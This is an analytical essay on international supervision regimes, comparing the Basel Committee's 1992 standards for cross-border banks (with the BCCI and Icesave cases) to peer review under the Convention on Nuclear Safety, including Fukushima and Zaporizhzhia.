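In July 1992 the Basel Committee restated parts of the Concordat as minimum standards that Group of Ten supervisors "expect each other to observe". It said the old principles were sound but that putting them into practice required more effort. Like the Concordat, the new text was not a treaty.

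Every international bank should have a home authority that can, in practice, supervise it on a consolidated basis. The authority must receive financial information on the bank's worldwide business and check, by inspection or other means, that it is reliable. It must also be able to stop the bank from opening offices in particular countries or adopting a corporate structure that hinders supervision. No authority had used such powers over BCCI as a whole.

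A bank that belongs to a larger group may have two home authorities, one for the bank and another for the group. Suppose a group based in country Z owns a bank in country X, and the bank wants to open a branch in country Y. Y's supervisor should find out about the supervision in both X and Z. This deals with the holding-company problem, because a supervisor who looked only at X would miss everything the group did elsewhere.

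A bank needs permission from both its home authority and the host country's authority to open an office abroad. The home authority decides first, but its consent takes effect only if the host agrees. Both should look at the bank's capital and how well it manages its risks, and the host should pay particular attention to how much support the parent could give the new office.

Before consenting, the authorities should also check whether the Concordat's division of supervisory work suits the particular bank. An authority that thinks it does not has to start talks on a different division. If it does nothing, the others will treat it as having accepted the Concordat's division. This was a sensible guard against the main weakness of joint responsibility, because an authority that had stayed silent could no longer easily claim after a failure that it had thought the job was someone else's.

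**Rights to information abroad.** Before either side consents, the two authorities should agree that each may gather the information it needs from its own banks' offices in the other's territory, by inspection or another method it accepts. A country with strict bank secrecy could keep its law, but its banks might then find it harder to expand.

The host can restrict a foreign bank or refuse it entry. It has to check that the agreement on information exists, that the home authorities have consented, and that they can supervise the whole group. To judge their ability, it should look at their legal powers, their administrative practice and its own past dealings with them. If the standards are not met and the home authorities will not or cannot start to fix the problem, the host should refuse the bank entry.

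A bank whose home supervision is inadequate can still be admitted in two ways. The host should give credit to a home authority that is actively building the missing powers, since some countries would need new laws and a strict test would have shut out their banks at once. Alternatively, the host may admit the bank, with whatever restrictions it thinks necessary, if the host itself adequately supervises the local business. The host's officials can then no longer blame the home authority if that business fails.

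Both exceptions are reasonable, but the first is easy to abuse. The Committee set no deadline for the work and did not define "actively". A country could draft a banking law, debate it for years and still claim the exception. The second exception is sounder in principle, although it suits a subsidiary much better than a branch.

The Committee decided that what information supervisors could share still had to be settled case by case, so it did not make information exchange a minimum standard. Instead, it asked for a "best-efforts" commitment to cooperate, particularly over documented allegations of fraud. Although the new standards would have made it harder for a bank built like BCCI to spread, they would therefore not have compelled the Bank of England to answer the Federal Reserve in 1990.

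### What refusal costs the home state

The Committee still could not enforce its own standards, but a supervisor could now act against a country that ignored them. It did not need that country's consent, because it only had to refuse that country's banks a licence in the supervisor's own jurisdiction.

The banks of a country with weak supervision bear this cost directly, which gives them a reason to press their government for a better supervisor. The pressure grows with the number of host countries that apply the test. Suppose that proper supervision would cost a small financial centre 10 a year, and that its banks earn 4 a year in each of five foreign markets. If one host turns them away, they lose 4, and the centre saves money by doing nothing. If three hosts do so, they lose 12, and supervision becomes worth paying for. A single large market may be enough, which is why the American statute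 mattered so much.

The pressure does not affect a bank that does not want to expand abroad, and it is weak where the host country badly wants the bank's business. A host that refuses a foreign bank gives up the wider choice of lenders that the bank would bring to local companies, and the bank's home government may complain of protectionism. Hüpkes (2006), in *The Legal Framework for Foreign Bank Entry*, explains that world trade rules on services allow exceptions for measures that protect depositors or the stability of the financial system. The rules do not define which measures qualify, and governments may not use the exception to avoid their trade commitments.

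Host countries can also restrict foreign banks without banning them. When Hüpkes wrote, Canada generally barred foreign branches from taking deposits below $150,000, and a full-service branch had to keep assets worth at least 5% of its liabilities or $5 million, whichever was greater, with an approved Canadian institution. Australia barred foreign banks from taking deposits under A$250,000 from individuals. Some countries required foreign banks to set up a local subsidiary, with its own capital and with directors who owed their duties to it and not to the parent. Hüpkes justifies such rules partly by a risk that later materialised, that in a crisis the home country might rewrite its laws under political pressure to favour its own people.

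### How supervisors judge each other now

In 1992 each host had to assess every home supervisor for itself. Since 1997 hosts have had common criteria, the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision*, which the Committee revised in 2006, 2012 and 2024. The 2024 version describes the principles as the de facto minimum standards for regulating and supervising banks anywhere. Supervisors from around the world endorsed it at a conference in Basel in April 2024.

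The Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) sets out 29 principles, each with a list of criteria. The first 13 concern the supervisor, and the other 16 concern the rules banks must follow. A supervisor needs legal powers, enough skilled staff, and freedom from interference by the government or the industry. The head of the agency should serve for a minimum term. The government may remove that person early only for reasons set out in law, or for incapacity or misconduct, and must publish the reason. These limits on removal matter to other countries because a supervisor whom a minister can dismiss for being strict offers them little protection.

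Principle 12 is the current standard for consolidated supervision. The home supervisor should understand the whole group, visit its foreign offices and consider how well host countries supervise them. It should limit the group's activities, or close foreign offices, if a business is too risky or the group's structure prevents effective supervision.

Principle 5 keeps the entry condition in a milder form. Before licensing a foreign bank, the host should establish that the home supervisor does not object. It should also determine whether that supervisor practises global consolidated supervision, and use the answer "to inform its approach to licensing and supervision". In 1992 the Committee wrote that a host should keep a bank out if the standards were not met and nobody was working to meet them. The newer wording still lets the host refuse, but it does less to stop a host supervisor who wants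 to admit a doubtful bank.

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the principles when they assess a country's financial system. Their staff examine laws and practice and grade the country on each principle, so a host can start from an outside opinion, though it may not be recent. The IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* notes that these assessments are voluntary for every country, even those that must accept the IMF's wider reviews of financial stability. A government that expects poor grades can decline, but other supervisors may count the refusal against it.

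Principle 13 calls for a supervisory college to handle day-to-day work on a particular bank. The home supervisor sets one up for any group with substantial business abroad, and includes the host supervisors of its relevant subsidiaries and significant branches. Members exchange their assessments of the group, plan joint work and prepare for a crisis. For a bank large enough to warrant one, the home supervisor should also develop a plan for winding up or restructuring the group if it fails. Unlike the BCCI college, whose supervisors each saw a part of the bank, a college under the present principles is led by a home supervisor who is supposed to see all of it.

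The European Union made this kind of cooperation compulsory. Alford's *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* traces how voluntary practice gave way over fifty years to regulations and directives, and eventually to a supranational supervisor within the European Central Bank. Bank failures and financial crises drove each step.

### Icesave

The most instructive failure occurred inside that European system and involved Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank. Landsbanki opened a branch in Britain in October 2006 and offered online savings accounts there under the name Icesave. British customers withdrew money in a run from February to April 2008. On 29 May 2008, Landsbanki began taking Icesave deposits in the Netherlands as well.

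The Dutch authorities could not have turned the bank away on the grounds that it was inadequately supervised at home. Iceland is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. A bank licensed in one EEA country can open branches in the others without further authorisation, an arrangement known as the single passport. The home country supervises the bank's solvency, and its deposit-guarantee scheme covers customers at the foreign branches. The EFTA Court, which hears EEA cases against those three countries, noted in its *Judgment of the Court* (2013) that the rules on deposit guarantees prevented countries from using depositor protection as a reason to obstruct each other's banks.

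European law had in effect decided in advance that every bank in the area could enter the other countries' markets. It treated home supervision as adequate because all the countries had adopted the same rules. Those rules required each country to have a guarantee scheme that covered at least €20,000 per depositor, but they did not set how much money the scheme should hold.

Iceland's deposit guarantee scheme had to hold at least 1% of the deposits it guaranteed. That could cover the failure of a small bank, and the surviving banks were supposed to make up any shortage. By March 2009, however, 93% of Iceland's commercial banking sector had failed. If guaranteed deposits were spread in the same proportion, a fund at the 1% minimum faced claims of up to 93% of those deposits, and the surviving banks, which held 7%, would have had to cover the other 92%. The money could only have come from the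 failed banks' remaining assets or from the state.

Landsbanki collapsed on 7 October 2008, a day after Icesave's customers lost access to their accounts. Over the next two weeks, Iceland moved domestic deposits to a new, state-created bank, where customers could still use them, but left the British and Dutch deposits behind. Britain froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law. It then compensated retail customers in full, the Netherlands paid savers up to €100,000 each, and both wanted Iceland to bear the cost of the minimum guarantee. The governments negotiated repayment deals, which Icelandic voters rejected in two referendums (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir 2013, *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes*).

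The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces EEA law against Iceland, took the case to court with the European Commission's support. It argued that Iceland owed an obligation of result, meaning that the state had to ensure depositors received the minimum within the time limit and pay them itself if everything else failed. It said the directive allowed for exceptional circumstances only by extending the deadline. Iceland replied that its duty was to set up a scheme and supervise it properly, and that the directive did not make the state the guarantor of its banks.

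The EFTA Court ruled for Iceland on 28 January 2013. It held that the directive required countries to introduce, officially recognise and supervise a scheme, but left the cost to the banks and did not require the state to pay when a whole banking system failed. The court added that a state guarantee would encourage banks to take risks and would distort competition between them. It also noted that the European legislature had since replaced a requirement that schemes "shall stipulate" a level of cover with one that member states "shall ensure" it, which suggested that the older text had placed a weaker duty on states.

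A second argument was that Iceland had discriminated against foreign savers. The court accepted that savers in Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands were in comparable positions when the bank became insolvent. But the guarantee scheme had treated them all alike, because Iceland moved the domestic deposits before the scheme's duty to pay arose. The Surveillance Authority had also chosen not to challenge the transfer itself. It asked only for a ruling that Iceland had to pay foreign savers the minimum, and a rule of equal treatment could not create that duty.

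Sanchez-Graells, in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, objected that the judgment greatly reduced the value of such schemes. He has a point, because a guarantee that lapses in a general crisis fails savers when they most need it. But the judgment is persuasive as a reading of the text. Courts should not infer a duty that could bankrupt a state from a directive that mentions only schemes and the banks that pay for them. The foreign depositors also had some protection under Iceland's emergency law, which put depositors ahead of the failed bank's other creditors. Iceland told the court that they stood to recover their money in full.

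The court left open whether the newer wording would require a state to pay in a crisis of that size. Brussels Report points out that if Iceland joined the EU, the EU's own court would decide any similar case under the current rules and would not be bound by the 2013 judgment.

Good supervision in Reykjavik might have kept Landsbanki from growing so large, but Icesave also exposed a gap in the 1992 standards. They cover whether the home authority can supervise the bank and whether the parent can support its foreign office, but barely address whether the home state could afford the bank's failure. A host free to set conditions might have insisted on a local subsidiary with its own capital and local deposit insurance. Since 1991, American law had required this of any foreign bank seeking small deposits, but under the single passport neither Britain nor the Netherlands could demand it.

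### Evidence from larger samples

BCCI and Icesave are single cases, remembered because they went wrong. Economists have also looked for patterns across many banks, and their results should lower confidence in the whole approach.

Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache tested the Core Principles in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2011), using data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They compared each country's grades with its banks' Z-scores, which are higher for safer banks. A Z-score is the sum of a bank's return on assets and its ratio of capital to assets, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with an average return of 1%, capital of 9% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, so its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

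There was no robust relationship between a country's supervision grades and the safety of its banks, whether the test used the overall grade or the grades for separate groups of principles. A similar test on whole banking systems also found none. This does not prove that supervision is useless, because assessors may be better at grading laws and procedures than at telling whether an examiner will confront a powerful bank, and a Z-score calculated in good years can miss the risks that cause a crisis. But a host country that admits a bank because its home country has good grades is relying on a measure with no demonstrated link to soundness.

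Strict rules at home can even make banks' lending abroad riskier. *"When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play"* (Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell, 2013) examines lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks that faced higher capital requirements or tighter limits on their activities at home tended to have lower lending standards abroad. So did banks whose home markets were easier to enter, and therefore probably more competitive. The effect was stronger where home supervision was less efficient. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the banks' home countries may explain some of the pattern. Still, it supports the Basel Committee's 1992 distinction between having rules and being able in practice to supervise a whole group. If a home state has demanding rules but oversees foreign business poorly, its banks may take more risk in neighbouring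 countries instead.

A home supervisor may also choose not to act even when it can. *Supervising Cross-Border Banks* (2013), by Thorsten Beck, Radomir Todorov and Wolf Wagner, examines when national authorities stepped in at failing banks during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Authorities let banks become more fragile before intervening when a larger share of the deposits and assets, and a smaller share of the owners, was foreign. They argue that closing a bank hurts its shareholders, while delay puts its depositors and borrowers at risk, so a national supervisor has an incentive to wait when the shareholders are at home and most of the depositors and borrowers are abroad.

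## State reports and peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

States with nuclear power plants have agreed under the Convention on Nuclear Safety to report to one another and answer questions. This duty is stricter than that of a bank's home supervisor, which can delay acting on a problem it foresees and seldom has to explain the delay to anyone abroad. The Convention is a treaty, so it is legally binding, unlike the Basel Concordat, but a party that breaks it faces no penalty.

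Governments negotiated the convention between 1992 and 1994, with the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl in mind. It came into force in October 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that sets nuclear safety standards, acts as its secretariat. The agency organises the meetings and passes on the documents but has no authority over the parties.

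### What a party must do

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1994) covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its preamble places responsibility for safety on the state with jurisdiction over the plant. That state is usually easy to identify, because the reactor, the operating company and the regulator are all in the same country.

Article 7 requires each state to have a legal framework that sets national safety rules, bars anyone from running a plant without a licence, and provides for inspections and enforcement, including suspending or revoking licences. Under Article 8, the state must also have a regulator with enough authority, expertise, money and staff. The state must take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. An official whose job is to help an industry grow will find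 it hard to close one of its plants, and a ministry that wants to attract AI companies would have the same conflict if it also regulated them.

Article 9 puts the prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, normally the company that runs the plant. The state must take appropriate steps to see that the company meets that responsibility.

The phrase "appropriate steps" recurs in most of the technical articles, which cover staffing, safety assessments, radiation, emergency plans, siting, design and operation. These are mostly obligations of conduct, so compliance depends on the steps a state takes, whether or not its plants have an accident. The Convention sets out general principles, and regulators and lawyers use the IAEA's detailed but non-binding standards to judge whether a step was appropriate.

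Article 6 deals with older plants, which were the main worry in 1994. A state must make all reasonably practicable improvements "as a matter of urgency". If it cannot bring a plant up to the necessary level, it "should" carry out plans to shut the plant as soon as practically possible, though it may consider its energy needs and the economic impact when choosing the date. The Convention uses "shall" nearly everywhere else. The drafters were most lenient about the most dangerous reactors, presumably because the countries that depended on them would not otherwise have signed.

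Neighbouring states have some rights of their own, though they cannot veto a proposed plant. A party must give the authorities of nearby states the information they need for emergency planning (Article 16). It must also consult neighbours that a proposed plant could affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to assess the danger themselves (Article 17).

Article 5 requires each party to report on the measures it has taken to meet each obligation. The parties review these reports at meetings held no more than three years apart, which every party must attend (Articles 20, 21 and 24).

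### A treaty without penalties

In the preamble, the parties call the Convention an "incentive Convention". The treaty relies on the benefits of membership, such as advice and a good reputation, and on each government's wish not to look careless in front of its peers. A state that falls short can expect pointed questions and a written finding, and will have to explain at the next meeting what it has done about the problem.

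A state that breaches the Convention will not face a fine or lose its vote. The other parties cannot send inspectors or order it to close a reactor. If two parties disagree about what the Convention requires, Article 29 only requires them to consult each other at a meeting. A breach still violates international law, but the Convention does not give an injured state a court in which to bring a claim.

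The parties cancelled the 2020 review meeting because of the pandemic and combined it with the next one, in March 2023. As a result, six years passed between reviews, twice the maximum allowed by Article 21.

The convention was deliberately mild. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) describes an effort to attract as many countries as possible, especially those in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union whose reactors might be unsafe. By 2010, every country with an operating civil power reactor had joined. Iran had not joined and was about to start its first power reactor. Russia was helping to build it, and Russian officials told the GAO that further help might depend on Iran's joining. Iran was still not a party in April 2026, an example of how even a mild treaty can fail to attract a government that does not want questions from outsiders.

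### The tenth review meeting

The tenth review began long before the delegates met in Vienna in April 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | The parties divide themselves into seven country groups. |
| 1 September 2025 | National reports are due. |
| 15 December 2025 | Written questions and comments are due. |
| 16 March 2026 | Answers are due. |
| 13–24 April 2026 | The parties meet, first mainly in country groups and then in plenary session. |

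A country group is a panel of about fourteen parties that review one another. Each group mixes countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Canada's group included Ukraine, Romania and Armenia, which have reactors, and Ghana and Iceland, which do not. A country without nuclear plants mainly reports on its laws, its regulator and its plans for responding to an accident across the border.

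The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out the procedure. The regulator should write the national report, with help from the companies that run the plants. Other parties then post questions on a secure website, and may question any party, including those outside their own group. A coordinator sorts the questions by article and looks for patterns. A rapporteur drafts a review of each country and circulates it two weeks before the meeting. Neither official may come from a country in the group they serve.

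The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety lists 98 parties, made up of 97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Eighty-seven attended the 2026 review meeting, but eight of them gave no presentation. Thirteen parties submitted no report and eleven submitted theirs late. None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports are less dangerous than they look. But China, which has one of the largest nuclear programmes in the world, was among those that reported late.

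The parties asked 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79, with about 96% of the answers arriving on time. Thirty-three parties asked no questions, including Mexico, which has a nuclear plant. Ukraine, which was at war, asked 276 and Canada asked 254, together nearly a tenth of the total.

The country groups met on five days. Each party presented its report, answered the questions that others had sent in advance, and took further questions at the meeting. The group then agreed on a country review report by consensus. The state under review belongs to the group that reviews it, so it takes part in agreeing the findings about itself. The review should record both agreement and disagreement, which gives a critical reviewer some protection. But a group that must reach consensus in a crowded week has good reason to soften its wording.

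The review groups record four kinds of findings. A Good Practice is something other countries might copy, and an Area of Good Performance is a more ordinary success. A Challenge is a weakness or difficult task that the country should work on before the next meeting, and a Suggestion is an improvement the group recommends. In 2026 the groups recorded 22 Good Practices, 207 Areas of Good Performance, 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions. Positive and critical findings were almost equal, at 229 to 221, with about two Challenges for each party that presented a report.

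Canada had four Challenges left from earlier meetings, according to CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation by staff of the Canadian regulator. Its review group closed two, one because Ontario had put a revised nuclear emergency plan into effect, and left two open, including one to update national guidance on emergency planning. The group added a new Challenge, to finish acting on an independent assessment of the regulator's safety culture, and concluded that Canada had met its obligations.

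This is sensible follow-up, and the record carries over from one meeting to the next. But the same staff thought the review "not always robust", citing, for example, that countries sometimes draft their own Challenges. A government that does this will probably pick a problem it already plans to fix. The parties as a whole also noted that groups had judged similar things differently, despite the checklists the parties had introduced to prevent this.

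When the meeting opened, only twelve national reports were public on the IAEA's website. Under a rule from the 2017 review, the secretariat publishes the others 90 days after the meeting unless the country concerned objects. Article 27 keeps the debates confidential, and the parties receive the country review reports through the secure site. A citizen can therefore learn that the groups found 164 Challenges in 2026, but often not which countries received them.

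### What the parties thought of it

In 2009 and 2010 the GAO surveyed the 64 states and organisations then bound by the Convention. Thirty-two completed the questionnaire, and the GAO also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, including eight that had not completed it. Nearly all the respondents found the Convention very or somewhat useful for nuclear safety, both in their own country and worldwide. Together they operated 404 of the world's 437 power reactors.

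They most often credited the duties to maintain an effective and independent regulator and to write the national report. American officials told the GAO that the report forces regulators and operators to think about even routine procedures, because foreign colleagues will read it. Questions at the 2008 meeting led the United States to agree to discuss stricter radiation standards with state governments and licence holders. Chinese and Pakistani representatives said the Convention had influenced their countries' decisions to make their regulators more independent.

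Half the respondents also complained that the lack of performance measures limited the Convention's usefulness, since nobody could tell from the reports whether a country was becoming safer. WANO, the operators' association, does publish such measures, including figures on unplanned automatic shutdowns. Half the respondents lacked the resources to attend meetings as fully as they wished, and more than three-quarters could not send somebody to every country group, because the groups meet at the same time.

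The GAO found that the parties that did not reply to its questionnaire resembled those that did in region, reactor types and EU membership, which suggests that the sample was representative. But the respondents were largely officials whose work the Convention reviews, so their good opinion of the process is weak evidence that it makes reactors safer. The specific examples are better evidence, but there are few of them, and China and Pakistan might have strengthened their regulators anyway as their nuclear industries grew.

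### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

The Convention faced its most serious test less than a year after the GAO published its report. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), as did the agency that promoted nuclear energy. *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Čavoški, 2013) argues that this arrangement breached Article 8. METI's minister, not NISA, held the power to issue and revoke licences. NISA had asked electricity companies to arrange for people to put questions favourable to nuclear power at government seminars. It also took two years to tell the public that Tepco, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had falsified inspection records. Japan's national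 reports under the Convention had described NISA's legal powers as a guarantee of its independence.

The other parties knew that independence was generally a weak point. At their first meeting, in 1999, they had asked about it in several countries. They concluded in their summary, on the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* page, that regulators generally appeared to act independently in practice, but that in some cases the law needed to make this clearer. The public summary of the 2008 meeting again mentioned concerns about some parties' regulators, without naming them. The public record does not show whether other governments pressed Japan in the closed sessions, or how hard.

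The public record is fuller for an expert mission that Japan invited in June 2007. In this type of mission, called an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), the IAEA sends senior regulators from other countries to compare a host's practice with IAEA safety standards. Ten experts from nine countries came to Tokyo, led by the head of the French regulator. They had read Japan's self-assessment beforehand, and over six days they interviewed officials and watched a plant inspection.

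This mission's own report is much milder than several later accounts, which claim that the mission warned Japan. In IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the experts found NISA "effectively independent" of the promoting agency and suggested only that the law could show this more clearly in future. They noted with apparent approval that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), however, reported that the IAEA gave the same advice about independence in 2007 as after the accident, and Čavoški writes that the mission raised the concern and that Japan did not take its recommendations into account.

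They did firmly recommend that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, whose responsibilities they found "intertwined". The IAEA repeated that advice in 2011. But the foreign experts had accepted an arrangement in which one minister was responsible for both the regulator and the promoter of nuclear power. Their reasoning resembles that of 1999, when the parties were also willing to accept independence in practice where the law was unclear. An inquiry by the Japanese parliament later called NISA's independence "a mockery".

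The Convention's reviewers and the IAEA's experts had different jobs, and neither group was supposed to check whether the sea wall at Fukushima was high enough. The parties had stated in 1999 that they did not review individual plants and had to rely on the accuracy of what each country told them. But they do review whether regulators are independent, and anyone could have consulted Japan's organisation chart for evidence on that. The experts seem more likely to have been too polite, or too used to such arrangements, than to have lacked information.

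Even the sharper findings had little effect at first. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan pointed out after the accident that the 2007 mission had been limited in scope and that Japan had not requested the usual follow-up visit. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry. An IAEA team that visited in January 2016 judged that the new body had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. The team also criticised Japan's inspection system. According to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), a Japanese regulator who had worked with the team told reporters that the 2007 mission had raised the same problem and that Japan had never acted. Japan amended its inspection law in 2017, ten years after the first mission.

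### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

In response to the Fukushima accident, the parties held a special meeting in August 2012 and revised their guidance to make the reviews more rigorous and more open. They also set up a working group to consider amendments to the Convention, as AFP's *Post-Fukushima meeting calls for more work on nuclear safety* (2012) reported.

Switzerland then proposed to add a binding objective to Article 18, which covers design and construction. States would have to ensure that new plants were designed to prevent accidents and, if one occurred, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. They would also have to use this objective to identify and carry out improvements at existing plants. This second requirement would have cost the most, because many older reactors would have needed major work.

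The parties could not agree on the proposed amendment at their 2014 meeting, but two-thirds of them voted to send it to a diplomatic conference. The conference met in Vienna in February 2015 and did not reach consensus either, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. American officials argued that an amendment would take years to come into force and would bind only the states that ratified it, leaving different parties with different duties. This was a fair objection to the procedure, but it would apply to amending almost any treaty.

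Instead, the conference unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. Its first principle is close to the Swiss text but covers only new plants. For existing plants, states should regularly assess safety with the same objective in mind and make the improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Under a third principle, national rules should take account of the IAEA's safety standards.

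Parties now report on how they follow the declaration as part of the review process. At the tenth meeting they recorded that the national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles", but the same governments had written those reports. A state that had done little to improve an old reactor could honestly report that nothing more had been practicable. A binding objective would at least have let the other parties argue about whether the reactor met it.

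### Zaporizhzhia

The duty to report on a nuclear plant is based on the assumption that the state controls it. In March 2022 Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear plant, Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Ukraine must still report on the plant, but its regulator can no longer enter the site.

The danger is physical as well as legal, because the plant has repeatedly lost all its outside electricity, which it needs to cool its fuel even when the reactors are shut down. The *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026), issued by two groups of European regulators, warns that emergency diesel generators are not designed to run a plant's safety systems for long periods. The regulators planned to work with their governments on a common position for the review meeting.

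In its national report for that meeting, Russia claimed that the plant had passed to its own jurisdiction. Ukraine's allies rejected the claim. A statement by EU countries, Euratom and partners, published by the EU's diplomatic service as *Convention on Nuclear Safety - Tenth Review Meeting* (2026), says the occupation prevents Ukraine from inspecting the plant (Article 7), ensuring that its regulator works effectively (Article 8) and seeing that the licence holder meets its responsibility (Article 9). The British government argued in *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and that a report by a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated it would undermine the whole peer review.

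The British argument is right in law, and a contrary rule would reward the seizure of nuclear plants. But it leaves reviewers with little to examine, because the state with the right to report cannot inspect the plant, and the other parties do not accept reports from the state that can. Much of what outsiders know about the plant comes from IAEA experts stationed there under an arrangement separate from the Convention.

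The parties' summary, which needed consensus and therefore Russia's agreement, refers to the dispute only indirectly. It records that "one Contracting Party" could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation through armed conflict. A footnote adds that parties disagreed about the reporting on the plant. The IAEA's director general had asked delegates to concentrate on technical matters and leave geopolitical ones to other bodies. Canada and like-minded countries nevertheless raised the issue in several country groups, and their regulators considered any mention of it in the summary a success.

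Wars of this kind are rare, but the difficulty would arise in any arrangement that makes one state answer for something another state controls. The Convention's drafters could usually assume that a reactor, unlike a bank's loan book, would stay under one government's control.

### Visiting experts and European law

IAEA missions remedy one weakness of the Convention's reviews by sending experts to the country, where they can watch an inspection and notice things that a government would not think, or wish, to put in a report. The agency's IRRS missions examine a regulator, and its Operational Safety Review Teams examine how a particular plant is run. The GAO counted 44 missions to regulators in 26 countries between 1992 and 2009, including those under an earlier name.

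But a country has to invite the mission, and it agrees the scope with the IAEA. The 2007 mission to Japan, for example, did not cover radiation protection at plants. The IAEA describes an IRRS as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and presents it as a way for regulators to learn from one another. The host can ignore the recommendations or, like Japan after 2007, postpone the follow-up visit. Japan's experience suggests that experts who visit a country are not necessarily more critical than reviewers who read its report in Vienna.

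The European Union has gone further by putting similar duties into law. A 2009 Euratom directive drew on the Convention and on IAEA standards, and member states had to write it into national law by mid-2011. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)790*, each state must keep its regulator functionally separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. The regulator must have the powers and resources to make licence holders comply and to demand proof that they have. States must also assess their systems at least once every ten years and invite an international peer review. Malta, which has no nuclear plants, gave its radiation protection board this task by law.

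The directive's wording on separation is not much stricter than Article 8's, but the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the directive, and the court can eventually impose fines. The directive also makes peer review, which would be optional under the IAEA's system, a legal duty, although the visiting experts still cannot give the regulator orders.

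The EU amended the directive in 2014, seven months before the diplomatic conference in Vienna, to include an objective much like the Swiss one. New plants must be designed to avoid large or early radioactive releases, and states must use the same objective as the reference for reasonably practicable improvements to older plants. Members must also take part in a joint review of a chosen technical topic at least every six years. EU members could not persuade the rest of the world to accept a binding objective, but they could adopt one among themselves because they already had a common legislature and court.

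The EU's strongest influence on reactor safety predates both versions of the directive. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had eight Soviet-designed reactors of the types that Western experts considered most dangerous. The EU made their closure a condition of membership, and all eight shut down permanently. Two of them, both in Lithuania, were RBMKs, the Chernobyl type. Russia was also a party to the Convention but faced no such condition. In 2010 it was still running eleven RBMKs, and its regulators told the GAO that upgrades had made them safe enough. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, reports in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that at the tenth review meeting the country presented itself for the first time as one without an operating nuclear installation.

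The comparison is imperfect because Russia is much larger and had more reactors to replace, and the EU helped pay for the closures. Still, eight closures are a far clearer result than any from the peer reviews, and they came from a condition of entry to the EU, much like the one that American law places on foreign banks. EU officials told the GAO that nobody had ever intended the Convention to close unsafe reactors.

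### Would publicity and penalties make officials less frank?

Most parties that the GAO consulted regarded confidentiality as essential. About two-thirds of survey respondents thought the public probably or definitely should not watch the review meetings, and some officials said their country's reports had become fuller because the process was confidential. Three-quarters of respondents thought the reports had improved over ten years. A regulator about to lose half its inspectors to retirement may get useful advice by admitting this in a closed meeting, but would be more likely to say that staffing was under control if journalists were present.

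The argument against penalties is even stronger because the reviewers depend on what each state tells them. Suppose a state faces a penalty of 10 if it admits a fault and 30 if it hides the fault and others find out. Hiding the fault carries a lower expected penalty unless the chance of discovery is more than one in three. Reviewers who read a report in Vienna and never visit the plant will seldom have that good a chance of discovering the fault. Penalties would therefore fall mostly on honest governments, at least until somebody had the right to inspect the plants.

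Critics answer that the arrangement suits weak regulators. Unlike some environmental treaties, the Convention has no procedure for dealing with non-compliance. Čavoški also points out that the IAEA's own safety advisory group had recommended independent experts as reviewers, but the parties chose state officials. Those officials know that their own country will be reviewed too, often in the same week, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The public cannot apply pressure instead, because it does not know what the reviewers found. Experts on other agreements that rely on peer review told the GAO that publicity can be important in getting states to comply.

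Japan's case supports the critics, though it does not show that secrecy was to blame, since the 2007 mission report is public and was still too lenient. The Convention's closed sessions may have been franker, but they did not lead Japan to separate its regulator from METI before the accident. The defenders' claim that confidentiality produces candour is also hard to test, because only the participants know how candid the sessions were.

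The documents differ a good deal in how sensitive they are, though the two sides tend to treat confidentiality as a single choice. The discussion could stay private while the national reports, the written questions and answers, and the final findings became public. Most of the GAO's respondents wanted the public to see more of the results but not to attend the discussion. By 2008 Slovenia and Switzerland had published their answers to other countries' questions after all four review meetings, and both continued to take part. However, voluntary publication has not been reliable. The number of parties that posted their national reports on the IAEA's public site fell from 30 of 55 in 2005 to 26 of 60 in 2008, and Japan was among those that stopped.

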